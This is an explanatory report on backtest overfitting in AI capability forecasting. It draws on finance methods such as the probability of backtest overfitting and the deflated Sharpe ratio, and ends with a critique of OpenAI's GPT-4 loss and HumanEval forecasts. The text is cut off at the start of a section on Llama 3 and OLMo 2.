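# Backtest overfitting in AI capability forecasting: how much past predictive success is real

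## Forecasts, backtests and explanations after the fact

AI capability forecasting means estimating what future artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Forecasters usually fit a curve to data on past systems and extend it to a later date or a larger training budget. Waiting to see whether a method works can take years, so many forecasters first check it against the past. In this check, called a backtest, the analyst runs the method on old data as if the outcomes were still unknown, then compares its output with what happened.

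Investors have long used backtests. *Backtesting with LLMs*, an explainer from the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the example of a rule that a company is cheap when its market value is below ten times last year's earnings. An analyst can list every company that met the rule at each past date and calculate what buying them would have earned. FutureSearch warns that rules that made money on old data rarely keep doing so, and the first reason it gives is overfitting.

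A method overfits when it matches the noise in its data as well as the underlying pattern. Backtest overfitting happens when an analyst tries many versions of a method and keeps the one that did best on past data. That version may have done best because it happened to match the noise, in which case it will do worse on new data. AI forecasting is prone to this because the record is short and analysts often pick their curve after the interesting result is public. Much of the evidence that forecasting methods can predict jumps in AI ability comes from tests on known outcomes. It is an open question how much of that success would carry over to models that did not exist when the forecast was made, and the answer differs from method to method.

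### What AI forecasters measure

A frontier model is one at or near the best of its time. Its training compute is the number of floating point operations (FLOP) used to train it. Loss measures how badly a model does at its training task, which for a language model is predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks test downstream tasks, which are things a person might want done, such as answering a question or fixing a program.

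A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's loss or score to its size, data or training compute. A common form for loss is

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where C is training compute and L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes. A sets the height of the curve above that floor, and α sets how fast the gap closes as compute grows. A developer trains a series of small pilot models, estimates the three constants from their losses, and computes the loss of a model too expensive to train on a guess. An error in α does more harm the farther the target lies from the pilots: the uncertainty grows with the logarithm of that distance, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains.

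A close fit to past data is weak evidence about a distant target, because curves that fit about equally well can give very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, built an artificial data set and found two curves that both came within 1 percent of the best possible fitting error. When extended to 300 times the range of the data, the two curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. On four real data sets, curves that fitted at least as well as the one produced by the standard procedure disagreed by factors of 14 to 146.

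### Decisions that rest on the forecasts

Mlodozeniec and Frei note that scaling-law forecasts can determine extremely expensive training decisions. Other spending depends less directly on AI progress. Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that the company owes this money even though its customers can leave at any time. Whether customers stay will depend partly on what future models can do.

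Safety rules rely on forecasts more openly. Developers can use the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice to meet their duties under its AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, signatories estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached, and give the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. A template for company safety frameworks from METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a section for these timelines. The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The chairs who drafted the chapter had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under the resulting obligations, and warned that on some estimates hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. A forecast that puts a dangerous capability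 too late may leave safeguards unready when the model arrives, while one that puts it too early leads developers and regulators to spend effort on the wrong thing.

### Four grades of evidence

The evidence that a method "predicted" a result can vary greatly in strength. The weakest is a retrospective fit, in which the analyst chooses a curve or an explanation after seeing all the outcomes. Such a fit can describe the past accurately and suggest a mechanism worth testing, but it has not yet been checked against a new case.

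A backtest with held-out models is stronger. The analyst fits the method to part of the record (the in-sample data) and scores it on the rest (the out-of-sample data). *Skaling* (2026) compared scaling-law formulas this way, fitting them to cheap training runs and scoring them on 112 expensive ones. The best general formula had an average error of 0.6 percent, about a quarter that of the widely used Chinchilla formula. It also matters how far the held-out models are from the in-sample data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports successful extrapolation across one order of magnitude, but farther out, estimates from separate samples of runs diverged. The sensible standard, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is success on held-out runs at the scale where someone will have to make a decision.

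A rolling test repeats the backtest in chronological order. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups, fitted their methods on the earliest group and scored them on the next, then fitted on the first two groups and scored on the third, and so on. This is closer to a forecaster's real position because the methods are never fitted on models released after the ones they predict. However, the outcomes already existed when the analyst designed the test.

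Only a registered prediction closes that gap, because the forecaster records the method, the target and the date before anyone could know the outcome.

An invented benchmark shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose the best model each year scored 12, 15, 22, 30, 41 and 57 percent. An analyst tries several curves and chooses a quadratic, in which the yearly gain grows by a constant amount.

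| Year | Best score (%) | Quadratic fitted to years 1–6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 15 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 22 | 21.2 |
| 4 | 30 | 30.1 |
| 5 | 41 | 41.9 |
| 6 | 57 | 56.5 |
| 7 | 64 | 74.1 |

The curve fits the past scores very well, missing each by less than one point. It also does well in a backtest. Fitted to years 1 to 4 alone, a quadratic gives 41 for year 5 and 55 for year 6. A rolling test misses by about three points in year 4, almost nothing in year 5 and about three points in year 6. But the analyst picked the quadratic after seeing all six scores, so the choice of shape already depended on years 5 and 6. The registered prediction for year 7 was 74, and the actual score was 64. One of the discarded curves, which levels off at 80 percent, had missed some past scores by nearly four points, but it gives between 61 and 62 for year 7.

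Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it matters if a theory was proposed before or after its evidence was known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher in which two people give the same list of results for 100 coin flips. One has watched the first 99 flips and guesses only the last. The other wrote the whole list in advance, and the first 99 entries have proved correct. The second person's prediction for the last flip deserves far more trust, because 99 correct predictions point to a reliable method.

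John Maynard Keynes thought it irrelevant whether a hypothesis comes before or after the data. He argued that a hypothesis proposed beforehand usually has some independent reason behind it, and that this reason is what makes it more credible. Colin Howson gave an example in which fitting after the fact is sound. If someone draws many tickets from an urn and uses the count of black ones to estimate their share, those same draws support the estimate well. The example works because the process is already known and only one number has to be estimated. AI forecasters are rarely in that position, and they often choose the shape of a curve from the same few data points that set its constants.

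The modern debate has settled on a middle position. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, report that even defenders of prediction largely agree that evidence a theory was built around gives it some support. They also report that "prediction" now covers evidence that was already available, provided the theorist did not use it. By that standard, a backtest against results the theorist did not use can be as good as a forecast that takes several years to check. But it is hard to show that the results were not used. A researcher who knew a result may have tailored the theory to it without noticing, and outsiders cannot inspect the researcher's reasoning. They don't need to if a dated record shows that the forecast was made before the result was known.

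### How known outcomes get into a forecast

A backtest can mislead without anyone cheating. One way this happens is through choosing among many trials, where a trial is any version of a method that someone tried, reported or not. Suppose a method with no skill has a one in twenty chance of producing an impressive backtest. If someone tries twenty unrelated methods like this, the chance that at least one produces an impressive backtest is 64 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a study, discussed by the statistician Leslie Kish, that compared a large number of infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. It found several high correlations, which such a wide search was likely to produce by luck. Finance has ways to estimate the effect of this selection, including the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), but they require a count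 of the trials.

Readers of AI papers can seldom make that count. Fitting one scaling law means choosing a formula, a set of models to train, the stages of training at which to measure them, and a procedure for finding the constants. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 supplied analysis code. Even full code may omit the choices that the researchers tried and dropped.

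Selection can also affect which targets and successes people report. A forecaster who makes predictions for ten benchmarks and later writes only about the two that came true has a perfect published record. The sample can also be biased unintentionally. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes test questions that researchers wrote after the events, using news reports. If a company closes early in 2025, reporters soon stop writing about it, so the test includes few questions about its later revenue, even though a forecaster in 2024 would have had to consider them.

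Leakage occurs when information about the outcome reaches a forecaster or a model that should not have it. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A 2025 backtest includes only questions whose answers are already settled, and she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so anyone who sees the question there can deduce that the answer is "no". They found that the answers to at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published data set, and at least 10 percent in another, could be deduced in a similar way. Search tools also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned an article on the mechanics of the US Electoral College, a connection that hardly existed until January 2021.

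Neither language models nor people can set aside what they have already learned when they predict past events. FutureSearch observes that human traders have always had to build their reputations on live results, because no one who knows how the Brexit vote went can say what they would have done in 2016 without that knowledge. A researcher who fits a curve to last year's AI models has the same problem, because they already know how those models performed.

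A forecast with none of these faults can still fail because the world changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models that took different tests on one capability scale and extends the frontier trend of 0.55 units a year to October 2028. It also notes that every model to push the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before answering, so the trend may already have shifted. Pimpale and colleagues similarly warned that their own forecasts might be too low, because they were based almost entirely on models from before the shift to reasoning models.

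Overfitting and a change in the world tend to produce different patterns of error. An overfitted method usually does worse from the first new models onward, even on those that developers built much like the old ones. A sound method keeps working until the world changes, and then other methods that relied on the same trend tend to miss in the same direction. A single miss, like the one in year 7 of the invented benchmark, is not enough to tell which failure occurred. The curve is a better clue in that example, because it reaches 118 percent in year 9 and so could never have been the right shape for long.

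### The questions to put to each case

Four questions do most of the work when someone claims that a method foresaw an AI result:

- How many alternatives were available?
- What did the forecaster fix beforehand?
- How many independent outcomes tested the forecast?
- Which simple baseline did it beat?

The number of alternatives includes the curves, metrics, task sets and start dates that the forecaster could easily have used instead, since a choice made after looking at the data is a selection even if nobody tested the others. A forecaster who commits to a formula in advance may not have fixed the whole forecast. They may still be free to decide later which models belong on the frontier, and that can be enough to make a poor forecast look accurate.

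The independence of data points is easy to misjudge, because many can share one source of error. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited a sample of the public evidence behind forecasts of AI progress. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 came from a single METR programme, which measures the length of task an AI can complete. Costa points out that these 52 are not independent replications, since they share tasks, procedures and a way of fitting the model. By a standard index of concentration, the 71 results were equivalent to evidence from fewer than two equally represented sources.

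The baseline matters because frontier scores tend to rise, so predicting a further rise deserves little credit. A fair baseline might repeat the latest score or add the average past gain to it. On the invented benchmark, the average gain was nine points a year, so the second rule gives 66 for year 7. It missed by two points, while the quadratic missed by ten.

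## How finance measures backtest overfitting

Finance researchers have calculated how much luck inflates the best result of many trials, and have built tests that correct for it. Most of their formulas use the Sharpe ratio, which measures a strategy's return relative to its risk, but several also work with other scores, such as the error of an AI forecast.

The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, such as a government bill, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. In annual terms,

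SR = (μ / σ)·√q

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the excess returns and q is the number of returns per year. A fund that beats the safe asset by 6 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percent, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

An analyst can only estimate the Sharpe ratio from a limited record. If the returns are independent and normally distributed, the estimate is centered on the true value with a variance of about (1 + SR²/2q)/y, where SR is the true annualized ratio, q is the number of returns per year and y is the number of years of data. A strategy with no skill has a true ratio of zero, so the standard error is 1/√y. With one year of data, the standard error is 1, and such a strategy has about a one in six chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 1.

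### The best of N strategies without skill

In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) considered an analyst who backtests N strategies of this kind on one year of data and keeps the best. If the strategies are independent, their estimated ratios behave like N draws from a standard normal distribution, so the problem is to find the average value of the largest draw.

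Let Z⁻¹[p] be the value that a single draw stays below with probability p. The level α = Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N] is then the one that, on average, one draw in N exceeds. The largest draw tends to lie a little above α. A theorem about extreme values gives the size of the gap: for large N, (max − α)/β approaches a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long right tail, where β = Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(Ne)] − α and e is the base of natural logarithms. The mean of that distribution is γ ≈ 0.5772, the Euler–Mascheroni constant. The expected maximum is therefore α + γβ, or

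E[max] ≈ (1 − γ)·Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N] + γ·Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(Ne)]

For ten trials, the two Z⁻¹ terms are 1.28 and 1.79, and their weighted sum is 1.57. An analyst who tests ten strategies with no predictive skill on a year of data can expect the best to show a Sharpe ratio of 1.57, even though its expected ratio on new data is zero.

More data reduces the effect, because with y years the expected maximum shrinks by a factor of √y. Solving for y gives the minimum backtest length, the number of years an analyst needs so that the best of N skill-less trials reaches a chosen Sharpe ratio only on average. With E[max] now standing for that chosen ratio,

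minimum length ≈ ( {(1 − γ)·Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N] + γ·Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(Ne)]} / E[max] )² < 2 ln N / E[max]²

The bound on the right is easier to remember but is several years longer than the approximation, as these values calculated from the two formulas show.

| Independent trials | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Years needed for a chosen ratio of 1 | Upper bound (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.39 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
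| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| 128 | 2.62 | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 | 13.8 |

With five years of data, an analyst can run about 45 independent trials before the expected best ratio from luck alone reaches 1. Bailey and colleagues write that an analyst who runs more trials than this is "almost guaranteed" to find a strategy with that ratio. That is too strong, because the chance that at least one of 45 trials reaches a ratio of 1 is about 44 percent. They also say that meeting the minimum length is necessary but not sufficient to avoid overfitting.

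Very few choices are needed to reach these counts. A strategy with seven on-off settings has 128 versions. In one demonstration, researchers generated about four years of daily prices as a random walk and searched for the best monthly trading rule, varying the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that did not account for the search gave a less than 1 percent chance that the rule's true ratio was below zero, even though the data contained no monthly pattern.

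In the same example, the formula would give an expected best ratio of about 1.9 if all 8,800 rules had been independent. The observed 1.27 is what about 100 independent trials would produce. Many of the rules were near copies that added little to the search, such as buying on the 11th or the 12th trading day of the month. The paper suggests estimating the effective number of trials with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation in a set of series.

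An overfitted strategy can lose money on new data rather than just averaging zero. In simulations where returns had no memory, the selected strategies had in-sample ratios between 1.2 and 2.6 and averaged zero afterwards. In simulations where returns tended to reverse, the strategies with the best in-sample results later lost money, because the lucky run that got them selected was also the part most likely to reverse.

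### Objections to a simple hold-out

The usual protection against overfitting is a hold-out, in which the analyst checks the finished strategy on out-of-sample data. The same four authors, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, give five objections:

- If the data are public, the researcher has quite likely used the hold-out period already while designing the strategy.
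- Even a researcher who left it alone knows roughly how markets behaved in those years, and may build that knowledge into the design without noticing.
- Small samples leave too little data on both sides of the split. The authors cite advice against using a hold-out with fewer than 1,000 observations, which for a strategy that trades weekly means about 20 years.
- In large samples a useful hold-out still consumes much of the data. Taking it from the end removes the most recent and often most relevant observations, while taking it from the start tests the strategy on the least relevant ones.
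- A hold-out takes no account of how many strategies the researcher tried.

If a researcher opens the hold-out only once, after making the final choice, the result is a fair estimate of that strategy's performance, however many others were tried before it. The number of trials becomes a problem when the researcher sees a poor result, adjusts the strategy and tests it on the same data again, or when many researchers use the same years and only the successful ones publish.

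Waiting for new data avoids the first two objections. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk for presenting a strategy at a conference and announcing that they would publish its results on the next six months of data. In this report's terms, that was a registered prediction. Few researchers want to wait, so Bailey and colleagues devised a way to get more information from existing data.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

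Their measure, PBO, is the chance that the trial ranked first in-sample falls below the median of all trials out-of-sample. They estimate it by combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV), which needs only the record of returns from every trial:

1. Arrange the returns in a matrix with one column for each of the N trials and one row for each of the T periods.
2. Cut the rows into an even number S of equal blocks, keeping neighbouring periods together.
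3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks. The chosen half serves as in-sample data and the other half as out-of-sample data.
4. For each split, find the trial that did best in-sample. Then rank all the trials out-of-sample, from 1 for the worst to N for the best, and note the rank r of the in-sample winner.
5. Convert that rank to a relative rank ω = r/(N + 1) and then to a logit, λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)). The logit is zero when the winner lands at the median and negative when it lands below.
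6. Count the splits with a negative logit. Their share of all splits is the estimated PBO.

An invented example with four trials and four blocks illustrates the procedure. The entries are profits, and total profit replaces the Sharpe ratio to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Block | Trial A | Trial B | Trial C | Trial D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
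| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 9 | 7 |

Trial A has the highest total, so an analyst would choose it. There are six ways to split four blocks into halves:

| In-sample blocks | Winner | Out-of-sample blocks | Winner's rank (4 = best) | ω | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A | 3, 4 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 1, 3 | A | 2, 4 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 1, 4 | A | 2, 3 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 2, 3 | B | 1, 4 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.41 |
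| 2, 4 | C | 1, 3 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 3, 4 | B | 1, 2 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.41 |

Five of the six logits are negative, so the estimated PBO is 83 percent. Trial A earned 11 of its 14 points in block 1. Whenever that block is in-sample, Trial A has the best in-sample score but finishes in the lower half on the remaining blocks.

Real applications use more blocks. Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks (S = 16) for most cases, which divides a four-year record into blocks of about three months. Sixteen blocks give 12,870 splits (misprinted as 12,780 in the paper). If past performance carries no information about future performance, the winner's out-of-sample rank can fall anywhere, and PBO should be near 50 percent. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy if its PBO is above 5 percent.

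In the paper's overfitted example, every in-sample Sharpe ratio was positive, mostly between 1 and 3, but about 78 percent of the out-of-sample ratios were negative and PBO was 74 percent. In its example of a real investment strategy, only 3 percent of the out-of-sample ratios were negative. The paper gives the strategy's PBO as 4 percent in one paragraph and 0.04 percent in another, both below the 5 percent limit.

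In the search for a monthly trading rule on the random walk, the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 and PBO was 55 percent. A second simulated price series included a real monthly effect, created by raising returns on the first five trading days. The best rule's Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but PBO fell to 13 percent. From the Sharpe ratios alone, it would have been hard to distinguish the real effect from the false one. However, a PBO of 13 percent is still above the 5 percent limit, so the test would have rejected the rule even though the effect was real.

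PBO also rises with the number of trials and falls with the amount of data, as expected. In a simulation of 99 strategies with a Sharpe ratio of zero and one with a ratio of 1, each with 1,000 observations, PBO was between 70 and 80 percent, because one of the 99 often beat the good strategy by luck in one half of the data. Doubling the number of trials raised PBO slightly. Doubling the length of the record lowered it to between 40 and 50 percent.

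### What CSCV can miss

Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019) make two criticisms of CSCV in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*. First, it does not fully preserve chronological order, since many splits choose a strategy on later blocks and test it on earlier ones. Second, the splits overlap heavily. With S = 16, all 12,870 splits reuse the same 16 blocks, so their results are strongly correlated.

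This overlap makes the method less precise than it appears. Bailey and colleagues calculate that 12,870 logits are enough to estimate PBO to within one percentage point, but their calculation treats the splits as independent. Sixteen blocks from one stretch of history contain far less information than that many independent splits would. In their own accuracy check, the mean CSCV estimate differed from a theoretical value by 2.1 percentage points on average and 9.9 at worst, nearly always on the cautious side. However, each mean came from 1,000 artificial data sets, while an analyst with one real record has only a single estimate.

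The estimate also depends on reporting the trials honestly. Leaving out failures makes PBO too low, and so does adding strategies nobody expected to work, because the winner then beats the median easily. A high PBO can also mislead. If all N strategies are good and nearly equal, the in-sample winner will often fall below the median out of sample, even though any of them would have made money. "The Probability of Backtest Overfitting" warns against searching for the strategy with the lowest PBO, since that search would itself overfit.

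CSCV cannot detect a backtest that is wrong for reasons other than overfitting. If markets change after the record ends, every block comes from the old conditions, and PBO may still look excellent. CSCV also misses programming errors. In *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026) ran identical strategies through five backtesting programs. The results agreed exactly when trading was free but differed by up to 3.71 percentage points in total return under the highest trading costs. While checking other software, they found that one widely used program divided the user's commission rate by 100 by default.

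### The deflated Sharpe ratio

PBO describes a whole selection process. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and Lopez de Prado, 2014) instead evaluates a single strategy, correcting its Sharpe ratio for inflation caused by the number of trials behind it and by returns that are not normally distributed.

The correction for non-normal returns comes from an earlier measure, the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which gives the probability that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds some benchmark. Slides by López de Prado from the finance group QWAFAFEW (2017) compare two funds that both have an estimated ratio of 1.59. The probability that the true ratio is above zero is 98.2 percent for the fund with normal returns and 91.3 percent for the fund with non-normal returns.

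The deflated version replaces the benchmark of zero with the ratio that the best of N skill-less trials would be expected to show:

DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + ((k − 1)/4)·SR²) ]

SR₀ = √V · { (1 − γ)·Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N] + γ·Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(Ne)] }

SR is the estimated Sharpe ratio per period (such as a day), not annualized. T is the number of returns, s is their skewness (how lopsided they are), and k is their kurtosis (how prone they are to extremes). Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution. V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, as *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) explains. The expression in braces is the expected maximum derived above, so every extra trial raises SR₀ and makes the test harder to pass.

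In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) applied the formula with an unusually complete count of trials. They tested whether language models that read company news could predict the prices of large US stocks. They chose their models and settings on data from 2025, then locked the analysis plan with a cryptographic hash before opening the results for January to July 2026. From the start, they recorded every filter, model and strategy variant they evaluated, and they had counted 545 trials when they scored the strategies.

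With 545 trials and 139 days of returns, SR₀ is 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 in annual terms. The strategy with the best result after trading costs had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.50, which is 0.094 a day. If its returns had been normal, the formula would give

Φ[ (0.094 − 0.262)·√138 ] = Φ[−1.97] ≈ 0.024

and 0.024 is also the highest value that the authors report for any strategy. Against a benchmark of zero, the same record would have given a probability of about 87 percent.

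This correction is severe, perhaps too severe. Many of the 545 trials were related, and most were not trading strategies at all, so V had to be a theoretical value instead of the variance across trials. But the paper's verdict does not depend on this correction. Before costs, none of the strategies reached the 95th percentile of 100 portfolios built on random signals, and after costs almost all the main strategies lost money.

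The study also shows how much results can differ between selection and test. After opening the 2026 results, Dehkordi and colleagues looked for conditions under which the models' predictions might work better. They examined 75 combinations of model and condition and kept the eight that had done well in both validation quarters of 2025, with Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8. On the 2026 data, the results for five of the eight changed sign and those for the other three were small. By then the ledger had grown to 1,620 trials.

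### Tests that compare the whole set of strategies

The deflated Sharpe ratio needs an estimate of how many trials were independent. The Reality Check, which the econometrician Halbert White published in 2000, avoids this by using the returns of every strategy at once. The analyst first finds the strategy that beat a benchmark by the widest margin, then creates thousands of artificial histories by drawing days at random from the real one. Each history uses the same days for every strategy, which preserves the correlations between strategies. In each history, the analyst subtracts every strategy's original average margin, which removes any real advantage, and records the largest margin that remains. The p-value is the share of histories in which that margin is larger than the one actually observed.

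The Reality Check treats even a terrible strategy as if it were as good as the benchmark. Adding many poor and erratic strategies to the set can therefore make a good one harder to detect. Peter Hansen's test of Superior Predictive Ability (2005) adjusts the artificial histories so that clearly bad strategies count for less. Yin and colleagues note that this gives the test more power. Romano and Wolf extended the approach to identify every strategy that beats the benchmark, not only the best one.

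Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu start from ordinary significance tests instead. To allow for n independent tests, they replace a p-value p with 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so 0.05 becomes 0.401 after ten tests. They then find the lower Sharpe ratio that would have given this adjusted p-value in a single test, and call the reduction a haircut. Koshiyama and Firoozye point out that it is unclear what should count as a test. Analysts learn from one another's work on the same data, and it may be impossible to find anyone who knows nothing about financial history.

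### What happened to published strategies

If backtest overfitting is common, strategies should do worse after researchers publish them or investors start using them. They usually do, although overfitting is only part of the reason.

Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared backtests with live results for 215 strategies that financial firms had promoted to investors. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73 percent, according to the abstract reproduced in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016). Firms choose which strategies to promote, and an attractive backtest helps sell them, so this sample should be strongly selected for good backtests.

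*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 strategies that people had written and backtested on the trading platform Quantopian. The backtests covered 2010 to 2015, and the later results ran from June 2015 to February 2016. *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies* (LeCompte) reports that individual measures of backtest performance explained only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in the later results. Even accurate backtests would have explained little of that variation, because the later period lasted only about eight months and a Sharpe ratio estimated over that time has a standard error of about 1.2. The 73 percent fall in the promoted strategies is stronger evidence of inflated backtests, because random noise in the live results would raise some ratios and reduce others without lowering the median so far.

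David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) found that the returns from trading on published predictors of stock prices fall outside the original sample and fall again after publication. About half of the original return remains on average. They considered whether researchers had overfitted the predictors or investors had read the research and traded until most of the profit disappeared. In the second case, the backtest correctly measured a return that later shrank because the research was published.

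*Why and how systematic strategies decay* tries to separate these causes by looking for features that predict how far a strategy's Sharpe ratio will fall. Year of publication alone explains 30 percent of the variation, and the loss grows by five percentage points with each later year. This fits both explanations, since later researchers had searched more data and later investors had more money to trade on what they read. The other important features point to overfitting more directly. One is the number of operations needed to calculate the trading signal, which roughly measures how many choices the researcher could have made.

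Harvey, Liu and Heqing Zhu used the number of published predictors to gauge how much searching had been done. They argued that because hundreds of predictors had already been tested, a new one should have a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of at least 3.0 rather than the usual 2.0. They concluded that most claimed findings in this field are likely false.

Other researchers disagree. Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen (2023) found that most factors do replicate when the analyst pools evidence across factors. They argue that results for one factor are evidence about related ones, so a method that assesses each factor in isolation discards evidence in its favour. Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann rebuilt a large collection of published predictors and reproduced nearly all of the original results.

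These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Chen and Zimmermann showed that the published calculations were sound, but the original researchers may still have selected those results from a larger set. Jensen and colleagues tested whether the effects are real, while McLean and Pontiff measured how much of the return was left. A predictor that keeps half of its original return is real by most tests, but an investor who relied on the backtest would have expected twice what it later earned.

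## Predicting a large model from small ones: GPT-4 and a study of 46 tasks

Unlike investors, AI developers can test a forecast by fitting a scaling law to small models, then training a large one and comparing its results with the prediction. OpenAI made the best-known forecasts of this kind for GPT-4, a language model it released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two, one of the model's loss and one of its ability to write code.

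### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

For the first forecast, OpenAI measured loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It fitted the common scaling law for loss, a power law in compute plus a constant, to models that each used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without any partial results from it. OpenAI reports that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" and shows this in a plot, but gives no figure for the error.

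The second forecast used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. OpenAI measured how often smaller models solved each problem, called the pass rate, and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of that rate:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(−k)

E is an average over a group of problems, and α and k are constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, which corresponds to a pass rate of 100 percent. The models used for this fit were trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

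The logarithm is useful because small models rarely solve the harder problems. A rise in the pass rate from 1 to 10 percent counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100 percent, so progress is visible long before a model can solve a problem reliably. But a pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, given a large number of attempts.

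OpenAI says it registered the HumanEval forecasts before training finished, using only information available before training began. But it published the forecasts together with the results, so outsiders have no earlier record to check. They can't repeat the calculation either, because OpenAI withheld the model's size and training compute, and both plots give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

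OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It published a plot for only one group.

| HumanEval problems | What OpenAI published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest group | One sentence | GPT-4 did worse than forecast |
| Second easiest | Covered by a general remark | "Almost as well" as the plotted group |
| Third easiest | Plot | Very accurate |
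| Three harder groups | Covered by the same remark | "Almost as well" |
| 15 hardest problems | Left out of the groups | No forecast reported |

The sorting was fair because it depended only on the smaller models. The choice of which group to plot is a weaker point, because readers cannot see how large the miss on the easiest group was or how accurate the predictions described as doing "almost as well" were. If the groups were equal in size, the plotted one held about 25 problems, or 15 percent of the benchmark. GPT-4 scored 67.0 percent on HumanEval overall, against 48.1 percent for its predecessor GPT-3.5, and the report contains no advance forecast of that score.

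Leaving out the hardest problems matters more for anyone who wants warning of new abilities. The method needs some successes from every small model, so it works where the ability already exists in a weak form. It could not have forecast success on a problem that all the small models always failed.

OpenAI also reported a task on which simple extrapolation would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One entry, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI presented this as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

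OpenAI deserves considerable credit for the loss forecast, which it finalized early and which covered a gap of at least 10,000 times in compute. It also deserves credit for the coding forecast, but that covered only the average log pass rate on most of one benchmark. OpenAI did not report how many formulas it tried, whether it made forecasts for other benchmarks, or how a simple baseline would have done. All the results come from one training run, so the six groups are not six independent tests. OpenAI claimed only to have predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance, and the evidence supports that.

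### Forecasts for Llama 3 and OLMo 2

Other developers later tried to forecast ordinary benchmark scores. Most of them first predicted a loss from the scale of training, then predicted the score from that loss. Scale here means the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts, and the number of tokens, which are the short pieces of text the model trains on.

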